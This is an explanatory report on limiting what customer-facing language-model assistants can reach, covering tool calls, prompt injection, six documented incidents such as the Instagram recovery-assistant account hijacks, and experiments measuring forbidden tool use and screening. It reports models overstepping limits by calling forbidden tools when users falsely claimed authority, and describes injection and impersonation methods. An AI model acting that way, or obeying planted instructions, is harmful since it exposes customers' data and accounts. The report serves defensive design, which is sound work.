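# Tools for controlling and sandboxing what publicly facing language models can reach

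## What can a public-facing model reach, and where can its reach be limited?

A language model takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a database or send a message unless someone connects it to software that can. Companies now do this for models that talk to the public. For example, when a customer asks a shop's chat assistant about a parcel, the assistant fetches the parcel's status from the shop's records. The company that deploys the model is the operator, the person typing is the end user, and the functions the operator connects are tools. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so it can choose a tool, take in the result and choose again. Access control for such a system means deciding which data and functions the model can reach, and enforcing that decision in ordinary software outside the model.

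Many of these assistants run on small sites with no security staff. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 17 chatbot plugins. They found them on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 the following April. Users included local governments, universities and international airports. The most popular plugin began to support tools in February 2025, and two months later 144 of its chatbots had at least one switched on. Some searched the web or booked appointments, and 42 used functions that the site's own developers had written, for instance to track orders. The study left out enterprise platforms such as Zendesk and Intercom, so the total number of public assistants must be higher.

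### One tool call, step by step

Suppose, for example, that an online retailer has a support assistant on its website. The assistant has five tools, which let it search the help pages, look up an order, issue a refund, email a customer, and run short programs for calculations such as a partial refund with tax. Some visitors are logged in to a customer account, and others are anonymous.

A logged-in customer asks where order 48213 is. The program around the model, called the orchestrator, assembles the model's input from the retailer's instructions, the conversation so far, and a description of each tool and the arguments it takes. The model then outputs a tool call, which is a structured request that names the order-lookup function and gives 48213 as the argument. The orchestrator reads the call, queries the order database, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation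 back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a reply for the customer instead of another tool call.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a tool's description and result, but never the code behind it. If a tool looks up orders in a database, for example, the database password does not need to be in the model's input, and the model cannot disclose a password it never received.

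A model can output a request for a $9,000 refund, but nothing happens until some program carries it out. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an engineering post from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, argues that because the model can affect the world only through an orchestrator, the controls belong between the request and its execution. A careful design therefore treats the model as an untrusted actor.

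The operator does not always own the program that executes the model's tool calls. If the operator switches on web search, page fetching or code execution, Anthropic runs these tools on its own servers, and a call has usually finished before the operator's software receives notice of it. The operator therefore cannot run its own check before each call and depends on the settings the provider offers.

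The reply to the customer is also an easily overlooked output. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that if the chat window loads images or displays links, a web address in the reply can carry data to whoever owns that address. Here too, ordinary software (the retailer's web page) loads the images and displays the links, and the retailer can change it.

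Many operators connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The retailer might put its order system behind one MCP server and its email system behind another. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* calls an application like the retailer's the host. The host opens one client connection to each server, asks each server for a list of tools, passes the combined list to the model, and forwards the model's requests to the right server. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits when the project released the current version of the standard on 28 July 2026.

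The standard helps with access control because every tool uses the same message format, so a single program can inspect all the calls. But the shared format also makes it easy to combine tools from different authors without working out what they can do together, which is Willison's complaint about the standard. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. Whoever writes the server has to implement these requirements, because the message format cannot enforce them.

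### Why the requests cannot be trusted

The model receives the retailer's instructions, the customer's question and a help page fetched by the search tool as one run of text. Prompt injection happens when the model treats some of that text as an instruction although it came from someone with no right to give one. The name recalls SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection because a database firmly separates commands from data, and a properly built query keeps the user's text on the data side. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is misleading. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, so it has no such separation to enforce,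 and it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely.

In direct prompt injection, the end user types the malicious text, while in indirect prompt injection someone else plants it where a tool will retrieve it, and the end user may not know it is there. On a shop's site, it could be planted in a product review. Kaya and colleagues tested how often shop chatbots draw on such reviews. They randomly chose 100 e-commerce sites from those with a working chatbot on the most popular plugin. Customers could post reviews or comments on 41 of the sites, and 36 displayed them on product pages. When the researchers asked those 36 chatbots about customers' complaints, 13 gave details that could only have come from the reviews. The true share is probably larger, since the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots declined to discuss customers. A planted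 review can affect every later visitor whose question retrieves it.

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", uses it only for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and calls it jailbreaking when users trick a model directly. Kaya and colleagues count both as prompt injection, following OWASP, a foundation that publishes web security guidance. The broader definition suits public assistants better because the person typing may well be the attacker.

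### Borrowed authority

If the retailer cannot prevent a bad request, it can still limit what the request achieves. Under the long-standing rule of least privilege, a program or user gets only the access that the current job needs. An anonymous visitor who asks about the returns policy needs only the help pages, so the refund tool should not work during that conversation.

Applying the rule to agents is difficult. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with a phone app. The app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's task arrives in plain language and can change with the next message, so the permissions it needs can change too. This is a serious problem for an agent that browses the web for whatever its owner asks. The retailer's assistant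 is much closer to the phone app. It has five tools and a short list of legitimate jobs, so the retailer can set most of its permissions in advance.

The failure that occurs without least privilege is known from older computing as the confused deputy problem. In *The Confused Deputy*, the systems architect Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could collect statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user's and its own, and had no way to state which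 it was using for a given write.

A retailer's chatbot can expose one customer's data to another if its order-lookup tool connects to the database through a service account, an identity that belongs to the program and has the same permissions whoever is chatting. Suppose the account can read every order. If a visitor types someone else's order number, the model passes it to the tool, and the database returns a stranger's name and address because the query runs with the service account's permissions. The visitor doesn't need a clever prompt. AWS lists this failure among the dangers of a retail service agent without proper controls. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, also named privilege escalation, in which someone gains rights that nobody meant to give them, as a risk when it released guidance on agents with five partner agencies in May.

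David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A developer can fix Hardy's compiler but cannot be sure of having fixed a model, so an operator should assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. David C also cites a rule of thumb, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of any party whose text it processes. Applied strictly, this rule would take order lookup and refunds away from the retailer's assistant as soon as a search result contained a customer review. Keeping reviews out of the search index would restrict the assistant far less.

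### The lethal trifecta

Willison argues that an injected instruction can steal data when an agent has three things, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Such an agent can read an attacker's text, fetch private data and send it out. The retailer's assistant has all three, spread over several parts.

| Part of the assistant | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
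|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | No | Yes, anything a visitor types | Yes, the reply and any image or link in it |
| Search help pages | No, if the index holds only public pages | Yes, if the index includes reviews or comments | No |
| Look up an order | Yes | Sometimes, in gift messages and delivery notes | No |
| Issue a refund | No | No | No |
| Email a customer | No | No | Yes, above all if the model chooses the address |
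| Run code | Only what the operator leaves within its reach | No | Yes, if the code has network access |

In the indirect case, a logged-in customer asks about a product and about her order. The search returns a planted review, the order lookup has already put her address into the model's input, and the email tool can send the address out. The leak results from the combination of tools, not from a fault in any one of them. Willison observes that vendors who suffered such attacks usually fixed the problem by blocking the route through which data could leave.

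That repair does less for a public assistant than for a private one. Willison was writing for people who run an assistant over their own files, where the attacker is somewhere else and needs a channel to get the data out. On the retailer's site, the attacker can be the person in the chat. The visitor's message is untrusted content and the reply can carry data out, so two parts of the trifecta are present before the retailer connects any tools. Order lookup through a service account that can read every customer's orders adds the third, access to private data. The retailer cannot close the reply channel, so it should limit the model to fetching only data the current visitor may see.

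The refund row has no "yes" in it, but a fraudster would probably try the refund tool first. The trifecta is a test for data theft. It doesn't cover tools that move money or change records, where untrusted text and one powerful function are enough to cause harm. The model can also get a refund wrong by mistake, with no attacker involved.

### What changes when strangers are the users

A visitor to a public site may be anonymous and, unlike an employee who misuses an internal assistant, may have no contract or manager. The visitor can also try as many phrasings as the site allows and controls everything the browser transmits. Kaya and colleagues found that 8 of the 17 plugins they studied, in use on about 8,000 websites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking that it was genuine. A visitor could therefore alter the record of the assistant's earlier replies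 or add instructions that appeared to come from the operator. The maker of the most popular plugin fixed this after the researchers reported it.

The thousands of people who use the retailer's assistant also share the same search index, the same database connection and perhaps the same machine for running code, but they must not see one another's data. A file left over from an earlier task may belong to another customer, whereas on a personal assistant it would belong to the same user.

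Human approval, the usual safeguard for agents, is also weaker here. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, there should always be a human who can refuse a tool call, and applications should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. That makes sense for a programmer watching an agent work on her own laptop, but a customer asked to confirm a refund to himself will say yes. Confirmation is useless against a dishonest customer, though it gives some protection against indirect injection, since an honest customer can refuse to have her order details sent to an address she does not know. The retailer could ask its staff to approve actions instead, but AWS warns that people who must approve too much stop paying attention, and staff approval of every order lookup would defeat the purpose of the assistant. Staff can realistically approve large refunds but few other actions.

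### Five places to set a limit

Christodorescu and colleagues note that agents lack the built-in layers where an operating system can check what a program does, so a prompt leads straight to a tool call. The system's developer therefore has to choose where to put the checks, and there are five possible points along the path of a tool call.

The first is identity, meaning whose permissions the call uses. If order lookup runs with the logged-in customer's permissions, a request for someone else's order returns nothing, whatever the model wrote. An anonymous visitor can't retrieve any orders.

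The retailer next limits data retrieval by deciding which documents the search tool can return, and to whom. It keeps customer reviews and internal staff notes out of the model's input at this stage, because text that never reaches the model can't mislead it or leak from it.

A program can check each tool call against written rules before it runs. For example, if a customer asks for $900 back on her own $90 order, a rule that caps refunds at the price paid would block the refund. An identity check would let it through because the order is hers.

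The execution environment matters most for the code tool. Running a program is an approved call, and the retailer can learn little about what the program will do by checking the tool's name and arguments. In *The Agent Security Split*, Akinosho (2026), who develops an open-source tool server and so has a product to promote, distinguishes checks on tool calls from isolation by how they fail. The checks fail when an agent calls something it should not have. Isolation has to cope with an attacker taking over an approved tool while it runs, and the only remedy then is for the environment to contain little worth reaching. For example, it can leave out files from other sessions, which a program that computes sales tax doesn't need.

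The last place to limit the model's reach is the outbound connection, which includes the network addresses the code tool can contact, the recipients the email tool accepts, and the sites from which the chat window will load an image. The code tool needs no network access for calculations, and the email tool can take the recipient's address from the customer's account so that the model doesn't choose it.

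## What has gone wrong in customer-facing deployments?

Operators and their suppliers have left out limits at each of these points, and six cases are documented well enough to tell which limit was missing. In only one case did attackers use the flaw against real users. In the other five, researchers found a flaw and showed what an attacker could do with it. These demonstrations are good evidence that a control was missing but weak evidence about harm, because researchers normally stop before anyone gets hurt.

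### Instagram's account recovery assistant

Meta launched an AI support assistant in March 2026 and said it was rigorously testing its AI systems and building in safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*. People who could not log in to Instagram could ask the assistant, part of a system called High Touch Support, to email them a password reset link.

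The system sent the link to whatever address the person gave. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, explains that the system did not properly check whether this address matched the one on the account. Because it didn't reject other addresses, a stranger could receive the link, choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had switched on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code sent by text message.

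Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April and the discovery to 31 May. The total is probably an upper bound on the number of hijacked accounts. In its letter about the 37 users in Nebraska, Meta explained that it counted people whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had likely entered. Meta called the Nebraska number an upper bound because some of those people may have reset their own passwords. It had no obvious reason to count differently in Maine, and The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reads the total in the same way. Several other news reports treated the total as a count of hijacked accounts, and this week in security's *Meta confirms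 thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* put it at "at least" 20,225.

An intruder could read the account owner's direct messages and see contact details, date of birth and linked services. Meta said it did not know what information, if any, the intruders had looked at. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the accounts of the Obama White House and of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force briefly displayed pro-Iranian images. The hackers also claimed to have taken short account names worth more than half a million dollars on the resale market, but there is no other evidence for this.

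On the day it discovered the attacks, Meta switched the assistant off and cancelled every outstanding reset link from the faulty path. It then required a security check on the affected accounts and told their owners to set new passwords. The company promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and began reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

Meta took more than six weeks to notice the flaw. It dates the discovery to 31 May, the same day instructions for the attack began to spread on Telegram, so it seems to have learned of the flaw at about the same time as the public. Meta could have set a simple alarm for any reset link sent to an address that was not on file. There should have been none, but if Meta's total is roughly right, there may have been more than 400 a day on average.

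### Did the assistant fail, or the code behind it?

Meta said in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and it blamed a bug in "a separate code path". But Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that people have long talked human support staff into handing over other people's accounts, and that chatbots are just as eager to help and as easy to trick. On this view, Meta's mistake was to give a chatbot that could be tricked authority over who owns an account.

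Meta says the system emailed a reset link to the wrong address, but the hackers' video, as Krebs on Security describes it, shows the assistant first attaching a new email address to the account and then sending a code there. If the video is accurate, the assistant could change the record that proves ownership, which is a much larger power than sending a link. Meta did not answer the site's questions about the video.

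On either account, an ordinary program should have compared the address with the one on file and refused the request, so the disagreement matters less to designers of such systems than it seems to. With that check, the attacker's persuasiveness would not have mattered. The attack seems to have needed little persuasion anyway, since this week in security reported that the hackers simply asked and the chatbot complied. Meta therefore has a good case that the missing control belonged outside the model. But it is a stretch to conclude that the tool worked, because the model and the code path were parts of one recovery system, and that system sent strangers what they needed to get into other people's accounts.

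Goldin's worry applies more strongly to the task of account recovery than to the specific bug. A shop's order lookup can run with the logged-in customer's permissions, but account recovery cannot, because the person asking is not logged in. The assistant has to act with the company's own authority for someone whose identity is in doubt. If it mistakenly gives an attacker access, the other limits fail too, because every later check will treat the attacker as the account's owner.

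The safest design would take the email address from the account record, so that neither the visitor nor the model supplies it. But this doesn't help people who have lost access to that mailbox. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security lists relinking a lost email address among the tasks Meta built the assistant to handle. If Meta now insists on a match with the existing record, those people will presumably have to prove who they are in some other way, which is slow and annoying. It may also be unavoidable, since a thief could also claim to have lost access to the mailbox.

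### ServiceNow and the wrong user

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run their IT support and other internal services. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, mostly serves employees, so it is a borderline case. It belongs on the list because it also accepted messages from outside programs such as Slack, through an interface that anyone on the internet could contact.

In October 2025 Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found that an outsider who knew an employee's email address could use this interface as that employee. AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability* explains that the interface required a secret from any program that connected to it, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to all its customers. The interface then matched the sender to a user account by email address alone, without asking for a second factor.

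Costello considered these two faults fairly minor alone. An attacker could send the support staff a message in a colleague's name but would not receive the reply. The third weakness made the flaw critical. ServiceNow installed an example AI agent with its agent software, and it could create records in any database table, including those that hold users and their roles. Starting without a login, Costello used the agent to create an administrator account. The agent only had to be active; customers did not have to publish it in a chat channel. It asked for confirmation before making changes, but it asked the attacker, who was the person in the conversation.

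This case complicates the advice to run every tool call with the end user's permissions. ServiceNow's system did tie the agent's actions to a user's permissions, but to those of the wrong user. An over-privileged service account would have been a different fault, but the result for the victim would have been the same.

ServiceNow fixed the flaw on most of the systems it hosts on 30 October, a week after the report, by replacing the secrets and removing the example agent. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, made the flaw public on 12 January 2026 with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The company told reporters that it had no evidence of exploitation before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*, and CISA's assessment in the catalogue lists none either.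 AppOmni calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found to date, a ranking to treat with some caution because the same article advertises its product for protecting ServiceNow agents. ServiceNow has confirmed the flaw itself.

AppOmni had also found that ServiceNow's default settings grouped agents into teams whose members could call on one another. An employee with few rights could plant instructions in a record. When a more senior colleague's agent processed the record, it could call on a more powerful agent to carry them out. CyberScoop reports that this worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intentional and revised its documentation.

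### One chatbot's code, every chatbot's conversations

Many companies build their customer-service bots on Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud product. Developers can add their own Python code, called Code Blocks, which runs during a conversation. *Rogue Agent* (2026), by the security firm Varonis, reports that all the chatbots with Code Blocks in the same project (Google's unit for grouping a customer's cloud resources) shared an execution environment. One bot's code could overwrite a system file that handled the code of all of them.

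Anyone with permission to edit one chatbot could therefore read the other bots' conversations and make those bots display any message, such as a request to re-enter a password. The bots were not isolated from each other, the system file was not write-protected, and outbound connections were not restricted. Some Google customers set up a network perimeter, called VPC Service Controls, to stop data from leaving their projects, but the Code Blocks ran outside it, in an environment that Google managed and customers could not see into or restrict.

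A website visitor could not have done any of this by chatting. The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026) reports that the attacker needed the editing permission and that only organisations using Code Blocks were exposed. The realistic attacker is a dishonest employee or contractor, or someone who has stolen their login. The flaw was therefore much harder to exploit than Meta's, but a company that let an agency edit its least important bot would have been trusting that agency with all its other bots too.

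Varonis reported the problem in November 2025. Google issued a first update in April 2026 and finished the repair in June, and Varonis published its findings on 7 July. Google told Axios (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*) that it had "no known indication of customer compromise" and that customers did not need to do anything. Varonis also knew of no exploitation, but writes that it and Google recommend an audit of past changes to the bots. An audit seems wiser because, according to Varonis, Google's logs did not record the overwriting of the file and an attacker could restore the bot's visible settings afterwards. The lack of known victims is therefore weak evidence that nobody exploited the flaw.

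### An open door to the documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search tool fetches documents for a model to draw on. Filtering what the tool returns does not protect documents that can be reached another way. According to MITRE's *Deloitte AI Assist for Customer unauthenticated RAG corpus read and write* (2026), web addresses belonging to the Deloitte product answered requests from people who had not logged in. An attacker who knew some additional parameters could read from the document collection directly or add text to it.

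The ability to add text is arguably the more serious half of the flaw, because anyone who can write to the collection can plant an instruction there directly, without hiding it in a product review. There is no sign that anyone did, and CISA's assessment lists no exploitation. The severity score is a middling 4.8 out of 10 on the older of two scales and 6.3 on the newer, partly because of those additional parameters. NIST's *CVE-2026-57475 Detail* describes a companion flaw that let strangers make small additions to the product's configuration, though the system never used them. On 25 March 2026 Deloitte restricted network access to the exposed addresses and began requiring a login, a long-established safeguard that had been missing.

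### Eurostar, Lenovo and the chat window

The train operator Eurostar had a chatbot that answered general questions. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports that the security firm Pen Test Partners found in 2025 that Eurostar's server checked only the newest message of a conversation. A visitor could rewrite the earlier messages in the browser, and the model would receive them as genuine. Kaya and colleagues found the same fault in 8 of the 17 plugins they studied. Eurostar had planned for this problem by letting messages carry a cryptographic signature showing that they had passed the content checks, but CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* describes the server's enforcement as weak. The testers got the bot to reveal its hidden instructions and got the chat window to run a script contained in the bot's reply.

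Eurostar says the bot had no access to other systems and that no customer data was at risk. mldangelo, a developer who works on Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models, argued that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities. The developer reasoned that nobody had reached another customer's data or performed a forbidden action, and that getting past the content filter of a bot with no tools only produces different text. The developer accepted that the script was a real bug, but considered it low severity because the testers had run it only in their own browser.

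That judgement of severity seems right. Eurostar's case even supports limiting what a model can reach, because several checks failed with very little consequence. But the server accepted made-up conversation numbers, and the testers did not check whether this would have exposed other customers' chats. They were working under Eurostar's disclosure rules and did not try to open other people's conversations.

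Pen Test Partners reported the flaws to Eurostar on 11 June 2025 and wrote again a week later, but got no answer. Eurostar then changed its reporting process and lost its record of the report. At one point it accused the testers of blackmail. It eventually fixed the flaws.

Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, Lena, had a related fault with a more serious possible outcome. Researchers found they could use prompt injection to make Lena reply with code, which a browser then ran. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, lists theft of session cookies among the consequences. These cookies keep a browser logged in, so a thief who copies one can act as that user. The summary also mentions potential access to corporate systems. Lenovo has since patched the flaw. Both companies' web pages needed to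 treat the model's reply as untrusted text and remove or disable any code before displaying it.

### The cases compared

| Case | Missing control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Instagram recovery | Check that the email address belongs to the account | Exploited; up to 20,225 people affected |
| ServiceNow, Virtual Agent | Separate secret for each customer, proof of identity beyond an email address, limits on the example agent | Demonstrated; no known exploitation |
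| Google, Dialogflow CX | Isolation between chatbots, protected system files, limits on outbound connections | Demonstrated; no known exploitation |
| Deloitte, AI Assist for Customer | Login for access to the document collection | Found by a researcher; no known exploitation |
| Eurostar | Server-side check of the whole conversation, cleaning of replies | Demonstrated; no customer data at risk, according to Eurostar |
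| Lenovo, Lena | Cleaning of replies before display | Demonstrated; possible theft of login sessions |

This table can't show how often deployments fail, because it includes only cases that somebody had a reason to publish. Security firms found most of the flaws, and alarming findings about well-known companies help them win customers. AppOmni's article goes on to promote a product, and Varonis' invites readers to book a demonstration. The sceptic in the Eurostar dispute also works on a testing tool. Google pays for reports through a reward programme, which draws researchers towards large platforms and away from the thousands of small sites that run a chatbot plugin. That may be why the table includes so many suppliers' mistakes but no ordinary shop that connected its order database carelessly.

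Researchers sometimes test a copy instead of a live deployment. In 2025, for example, the security firm Zenity tested a replica of a customer-service agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making agents. Such a test can show that the product permits a dangerous configuration, but not how many companies have built one or whether the original had protections that the copy lacked.

Known attacks are also skewed toward those that attackers publicize or companies must report. Meta's attackers defaced prominent accounts and posted a video, and Meta then had to file notices with state authorities because the breach involved personal data. A fraudster who talks a shop's AI assistant into false refunds has good reason to keep quiet. The shop may never discover the fraud, and if it does, it may not have to notify anyone because it lost only its own money.

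## Can the model be relied on to follow access rules itself?

The easiest way to limit a model is to put the rules in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation in the model's input. Most operators already write one, so the retailer would need no new software to add a line saying that only logged-in customers may have refunds. Developers train their models to give such instructions more weight than anything a user types, so the line will usually work, but an access rule also has to hold when someone is trying to break it.

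### An experiment with forbidden tools

In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026), an independent researcher, measured how often models break a rule of this kind. Uppala assembled 507 tools in MCP format, covering services such as Stripe (payments) and GitHub (software development), and labelled each with a domain such as payments or analytics. Each simulated agent had a role that allowed it to use tools from only one domain. Uppala then wrote 200 tasks that tempted agents to use tools from another domain, with 50 tasks of each of four kinds: those that named the forbidden operation, only implied it, claimed special authority, or put a harmless request first. In one task, someone claiming to be the CFO told an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue an urgent $5,000 refund.

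Three models attempted every task: Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both small models that anyone can download, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In the first condition, the model received the tools of both domains, 71 to 182 in total, and was not told which ones it could use. The second added a system prompt that listed every permitted tool by name and forbade all others, regardless of how the task was framed. In the third, a proxy (a server between the model and the tools) removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The proxy also checked each call in case the model named a tool that was not on its list.

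| Model | Forbidden calls, no guidance | Forbidden calls, written list | Forbidden calls, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The models in the "no guidance" column had not been told what was off limits, so their rates do not measure disobedience. The paper's abstract blurs this by describing rates of 48–68% as occurring "even when explicitly instructed not to". The rates that matter to an operator are those with the written list, and they differ too much between models to be chance. With 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is 30.5% to 43.9% for Qwen and 1.8% to 7.7% for Llama. Claims of authority were the most effective attack on Haiku, which made the forbidden call in 22% of those tasks despite the list. Qwen did worst when the request only implied the forbidden action, making the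 call in 58% of those tasks.

The proxy's 0% follows from its design, so it would be the same for any model. A model cannot pick a tool it isn't shown, and if it outputs the tool's name anyway, the second check refuses the call. The proxy's own processing took a median of 1.5 milliseconds and stayed under 4.5 milliseconds for 99% of requests, compared with half a second to 30 seconds for a typical model response. Uppala ran it on a single machine and warns that network traffic and heavy use would add to the delay.

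The main test probably overstates how often the models would break access rules in real use, because Uppala's software forced them to call a tool on every task. In a follow-up, the models could decline 100 requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. With the written list, Haiku called no tool in 99% of these cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. Haiku's high figure may only reflect a general tendency not to call tools, since it completed just 19% of the legitimate requests in the follow-up.

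Uppala tested only one wording of the prompt and accepts that a better one might lower the rates. The sample was also small, with only three models, all well behind the best available when the paper appeared in May 2026. The proxy trusts the tool descriptions in its registry and the signed token that states the agent's role, so a malicious description or a stolen signing key would defeat it. It also does not cover an agent that passes work to another agent with wider permissions.

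Another limit of the experiment matters at least as much to the retailer. The experiment counts a call as forbidden only if the tool belongs to the wrong domain, so an agent that is allowed to issue refunds would pass even if it refunded the wrong amount. The retailer can hide the refund tool from anonymous visitors, but the agent needs it to help a logged-in customer with a broken vase. Something other than the tool list then has to decide whether a given refund is proper.

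### A second model as a screen

An operator can have a second model check the first, as a middle option between trusting the model and writing fixed rules. The checker is often a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories such as "injection" and "harmless". It can screen the main model's input, its tool calls, or its final reply.

Amazon sells such a screen as Bedrock Guardrails, and in June 2026 built it into the policy feature of its agent gateway, a server through which every tool call passes. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), the screen can examine the input of every call to a tool, agent or model behind the gateway, and the output of every authorised action. It looks for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive information, and can block what it finds. The policy feature also has written rules, which refuse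 any call they do not expressly permit. Ishikawa (2026), in *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, describes the control these rules provide as "deterministic", meaning that the same request always gets the same answer. The gateway can make sure that the screen examines every call, but the screen's verdict is a statistical guess, and AWS's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rate.

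Operators who prefer to run their own screen can use open-source toolkits such as Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails and Meta's LlamaFirewall. Researchers are also testing general-purpose language models as judges of individual tool calls. In *ToolFence* (2026), the judge receives the user's request and the proposed call with its arguments, and refuses the call if uncertain. It can also receive labels showing whether each argument's value came from the user, a tool's result or the model itself. An email address that first appeared in a search result, for example, is more suspicious than one the customer typed. *MetaPermit* (2026) compares a simple judge that answers "permit" or "deny" directly with one that only fills in a fixed set of attributes describing the call, which leaves a record that people can audit.

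These judges suit a personal assistant better than a public one. The simple judge in *MetaPermit* checks for calls that depart from what the user wanted and calls that leak the user's private information. Neither check covers a customer who lies about a missing parcel to get a refund. Because the customer asked for the refund, a judge that compares the call with the request should approve it. To detect the lie, the judge would also need the retailer's refund policy and the delivery record.

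Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives the best recent figures on how much screening helps. Anthropic uses classifiers, which it calls probes, to inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8%. They helped Claude Sonnet 5 much less, cutting its rate from 19.5% to 15.8%. In tests where Fable 5.1 operated a graphical interface, the rate was 0.07% with or without probes. Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate with these results.

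Some screens stop far more attacks than others. In an older test of Anthropic's browser extension, the company's first safeguards lowered attackers' success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved version lowered it to 1.4%. An operator who buys a product labelled "injection protection" could be getting a weak screen or an effective one.

### How good are the best models?

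Newer models resist planted instructions far better than the models in Uppala's experiment resisted temptation, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. Without any probes, single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. No attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in the scenarios where the model used ordinary tools, which are the most similar to a shop's assistant. Among other companies' models, the best let attackers through 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and most let them through between 24% and 53% of the time.

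A published attack success rate applies to one set of attacks, and the attacks keep changing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Claude Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changing some test conditions. Comparing rates between companies is even harder. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services.

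The model that answers may not be the one the operator chose. When Anthropic's filter for cybersecurity content blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. Every successful attack in the 56.9% figure went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A shop's assistant would trigger that filter much less often than a coding agent, but the operator should still find out whether its provider substitutes models and, if so, test the substitute too.

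Nearly all of these tests use text planted by a third party, so they are little guide to how the assistant responds when a visitor lies to it directly. The evidence on direct lies is less encouraging. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. The false CFO in Uppala's experiment made this kind of claim.

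### A million conversations a month

Suppose the retailer's assistant handles a million conversations a month. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of conversations that contain an attack, multiplied by the share of attacks that succeed. The first number is hard to find, but SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a report by the security firm Check Point in which detections of indirect injection approached 1% of all observed prompts in the spring of 2026. Some of those detections may be false alarms, and the prompts did not necessarily come from shops, so 1% is best treated as a high guess. The table also shows results for attack rates ten and a hundred times lower.

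| Share of attacks that succeed | 100 attacks a month | 1,000 attacks | 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Fable 5.1, one attempt, benchmark attacks) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 4.0% (Llama 3.1 8B with a written list) | 4 | 40 | 400 |
| 11.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5 with a written list) | 12 | 115 | 1,150 |
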